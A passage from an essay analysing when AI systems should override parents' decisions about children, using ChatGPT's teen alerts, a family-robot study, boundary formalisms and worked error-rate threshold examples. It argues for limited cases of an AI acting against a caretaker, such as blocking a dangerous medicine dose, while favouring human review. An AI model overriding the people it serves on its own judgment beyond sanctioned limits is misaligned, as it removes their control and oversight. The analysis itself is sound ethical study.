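OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes an alert system for parents and teenagers who link their ChatGPT accounts. If the software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. RBC-Ukraine's *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT* reports that the company aims to do this within an hour.

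OpenAI accepted some false alarms because it thought staying silent would be worse. It was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent.

The requirement of acute distress makes this a kind of harm threshold, but an alert informs caretakers rather than overriding them. The teenager loses control over a secret, while the parents decide what to do next and may do nothing. Even the emergency services would mainly stand in for a parent who couldn't be reached. The 2025 announcement makes no exception for a teenager whose distress comes from a parent's violence, and an alert to that parent could put her in more danger.

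OpenAI has since widened the rule. In July 2026, it began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violence (Moon, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, 2026). According to the update in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of OpenAI's announcement, these alerts don't cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders and promised to limit what they reveal (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Meta has also announced that it will tell parents if their child discusses self-harm with its chatbot, according to Semafor.

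These alerts reach only some families, because both the teenager and the parent must agree to use the controls (Fortune, 2026). According to Semafor, teenagers have little incentive to link their accounts.

The reliability of the alerts is also unclear. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests in the summer of 2026, using some accounts linked to a parent and others not. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the result in its title, but that count gives a miss rate only if every prompt called for an alert, and parents can't receive alerts from unlinked accounts. The News' *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reports, more usefully, that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have referred the user to crisis support. OpenAI replied that the tests don't reflect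 how its safeguards work in practice.

### What families want from a robot

Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, asked six families with children aged seven to eleven about a home robot called Haru. In one scenario, a girl called Ellie eats an extra cookie, and the families had to say whether Haru may tell her parents if they ask. Across the scenarios, parents often adopted their child's answer when they thought children should have some control over the matter, such as homework or tidying toys, or when the child gave a reason they found acceptable. When parent and child disagreed, they rejected a plain yes or no and came up with a third answer.

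Six families' answers about cookies and homework suggest that families want to negotiate a robot's role among themselves, which a fixed rule for overriding parents wouldn't allow. But those answers can't show what parents would accept in an emergency. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) found that parents expected safety protections to be built in and active throughout play, though parents can want firm protections against what the machine might do without wanting it to police them.

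Parents may also have authority over whether the system is in the house. *Case Study* (2020), an article on the ethics of language technology, treats a parent's autonomy as including the choice of whom a child may interact with, and applies this to virtual assistants. A mother who fears that her assistant will report her can switch it off. If systems override parents too readily, some of the families that most need their advice will stop using them.

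### When a baby has her own boundary

Some AI safety researchers want to define safe behaviour by drawing boundaries around people that AI systems must respect. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), the researcher known online as davidad says his ultimate goal is to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and excluding humans from cooperation.

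In Davidad's example of how this can go wrong, a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an "overzealous boundary-protector" stops the scalpel from piercing her skin. He hopes that "boundary protocols" would let people consent to such things, though he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

A baby who needs the same operation can't consent, so someone must consent for her. If she has a boundary of her own, a protocol must specify what her parents may permit, or they could consent to anything. If she is inside her parents' boundary, respecting that boundary doesn't protect her from them.

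In a comment on the dialogue, a reader called miyazono asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and nobody there answered. The reader suggested that people may have to choose some boundaries by following local law and custom, as they already do with property. A legislature could give every child a boundary at birth, but it would still have to decide how far parents may consent on the child's behalf.

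### Why a fallible system needs a threshold

The best argument for a threshold is that an AI system will often misjudge harm. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 decisions by parents, of which 200 would each cause the child 30 points of harm and the rest would cause none. The system's estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 10 points of the true harm.

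| Override if estimated harm is above | Harmful decisions caught, out of 200 | Harmless decisions wrongly overridden, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | 4,900 |
| 20 | 168 | 223 |
| 30 | 100 | 13 |

An AI system that overrides parents whenever it estimates any gain for the child will overrule half of the parents who are doing nothing wrong, because half of its errors overestimate the harm. Raising the override threshold to 20 leaves 32 children unprotected but prevents the system from overruling nearly 4,700 families.

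The lower line prevents about 940 more points of harm than the line at 20, but it takes about 4,700 more overrides. If each extra override does a family more than a fifth of a point of harm, the line at 20 is better overall. The distress of a wrongful override would surely exceed that on a scale where serious harm scores 30.

Even with a threshold of 20, 223 of the 391 overrides are mistakes. Harmless decisions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more mistaken overrides than there are children in danger. This is a strong reason not to let such a system act alone.

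### A maximiser that counts its own errors

Someone who wants the system to do whatever is best for the child can object that the comparison is unfair. A competent maximiser wouldn't take its estimates at face value. It would know that serious harm is rare and that high estimates are often errors. In the example, the odds that a decision with estimated harm *x* is really harmful are:

(200 ÷ 9,800) × e^(0.3*x* − 4.5)

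The odds that a decision is harmful depend on how common harm is and on how much more likely the system is to produce a given estimate for a harmful decision than for a harmless one. For an estimate of 10, the odds are only about 1 to 220, so the expected harm is about 0.14 points. If an override does 5 points of harm and a harmful decision does 30, the maximiser will override only when the probability of harm exceeds one sixth, because 30 × 1/6 = 5. This happens when the estimate is above 22.6, so the maximiser behaves just like a system with that threshold.

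The same calculation suggests a separate threshold for each kind of response. The burdens in the table below are invented, and the table assumes that each response would prevent the whole harm, which overstates how well advice works.

| Response | Cost each time | Worthwhile if estimated harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Advise against the choice | 0.1 | 9 |
| Refuse an instruction | 1 | 17 |
| Alert someone | 2 | 19 |
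| Act against the caretaker | 10 | 26 |

The objection shows that error alone doesn't require a separate moral principle against minor interventions. A maximiser has one advantage in that it can adjust its cutoff for intervening to suit the setting. If half the decisions were harmful, as might happen in families already known to child protection staff, its cutoff for an override that does 5 points of harm would fall to about 10.

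But the system needs an accurate estimate of how common harm is. If it estimated that one decision in five was harmful when the true rate was one in fifty, its line would fall to about 14 and it would wrongly override about 750 parents. Parents and regulators can also check a published threshold more easily than a system's estimate of how many parents are dangerous.

The two approaches would differ most for a system that never made mistakes and could override a caretaker without doing any harm. A maximiser would then correct every choice even one point worse than the best, including the mother's choice of the decent school. Whether it should leave such choices alone depends on the arguments for parental authority, which better estimates can't settle.

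### Biased estimates and small harms

A single model may advise thousands of families and make the same mistake about all of them, whereas random errors vary between families. Suppose it rates the practices of one religious community 15 points too harmful. With a threshold of 20, it would wrongly override 31 per cent of that community's harmless decisions, compared with 2.3 per cent elsewhere. The Czech divorce study, in which some models treated a parent differently depending on whether the parent was given a name, suggests that such biases are a concern. Developers would have to look for them by changing irrelevant details and checking whether the model's ratings change, since a threshold only hides the smaller biases.

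Small harms can also add up when each is below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a child who lost 4 points from each of ten choices. A system that keeps records on a family could add up its estimates, but the errors would add up too. If the errors are independent, the total of ten estimates has a standard deviation of about 32 points. The system would need a threshold of about 63 points for the total to avoid wrongly overriding more than 2.3 per cent of harmless families. If a child had really lost 40 points, the estimated total would exceed that threshold only 23 per cent of the time. Measuring the child's condition directly, for instance by weighing a child who may be underfed, would probably work better than adding up estimates for each meal.

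All these calculations measure a child's life on a single scale. London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that a person is entitled to function above a minimum in each of several spheres of life, and that a single scale wrongly allows any loss to be offset by a gain elsewhere. They aren't discussing parents and don't intend their model to be automated.

A minimum score for each sphere would still help with the cold but high-achieving Home C, which scored 2 for warmth and 8 for achievement. If the minimum is 4, the home falls short however much weight a judge gives to warmth. But each extra sphere makes a false alarm more likely. If a system checked ten spheres separately, each with a 2.3 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one check would wrongly show harm for about 21 per cent of harmless decisions.

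### After the threshold is crossed

Under section 31, an English court that finds significant harm must then ask what is best for the child. A system that judged the asthmatic boy to be in serious danger would have to ask the same question. It could ring his father, his doctor or an ambulance, or have the robot give him the inhaler, and each option has different risks for his health and his family. The harm threshold doesn't rank these options, so the system would still have to decide what is in his best interests, with all the doubts about that standard, when a mistake may do most damage.

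This is a good reason for the system to hand the decision to a person with authority to make it. Hutler and colleagues want robots to recognise which possible harms they are responsible for, and either avoid them or call for human attention. They would leave decisions that are too ethically complex for robots to trained professionals. A doctor can examine the boy and listen to his mother, and a court can hear an appeal. False alarms also do less damage if a person checks them first, so a system that only alerts someone can have a lower threshold than one that acts.

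Sometimes an AI system has no time to consult anyone before it acts. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object. This would seldom override a caretaker's wishes, because nearly every parent would want it. A harder case is a father who ignores a warning and is about to give his daughter ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If a robot can safely keep the bottle from him until a pharmacist is on the line, it blocks his decision for a few minutes but doesn't decide how to treat her. Diekema's requirement to use the least intrusive option supports such a brief delay.

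Someone also has to set the threshold and choose who receives the alerts, and for ChatGPT that is currently OpenAI. Hutler and colleagues think democratic institutions should ultimately decide which trade-offs robots may make, and letting an AI system overrule a parent seems a clear example.

They also want robots to be able to explain their decisions by citing the harm those decisions were meant to avoid. If the system rings the asthmatic boy's doctor, it should therefore tell his mother that it did and why. She may have spoken to a nurse an hour earlier, given him the inhaler and been told he could safely wait until morning.
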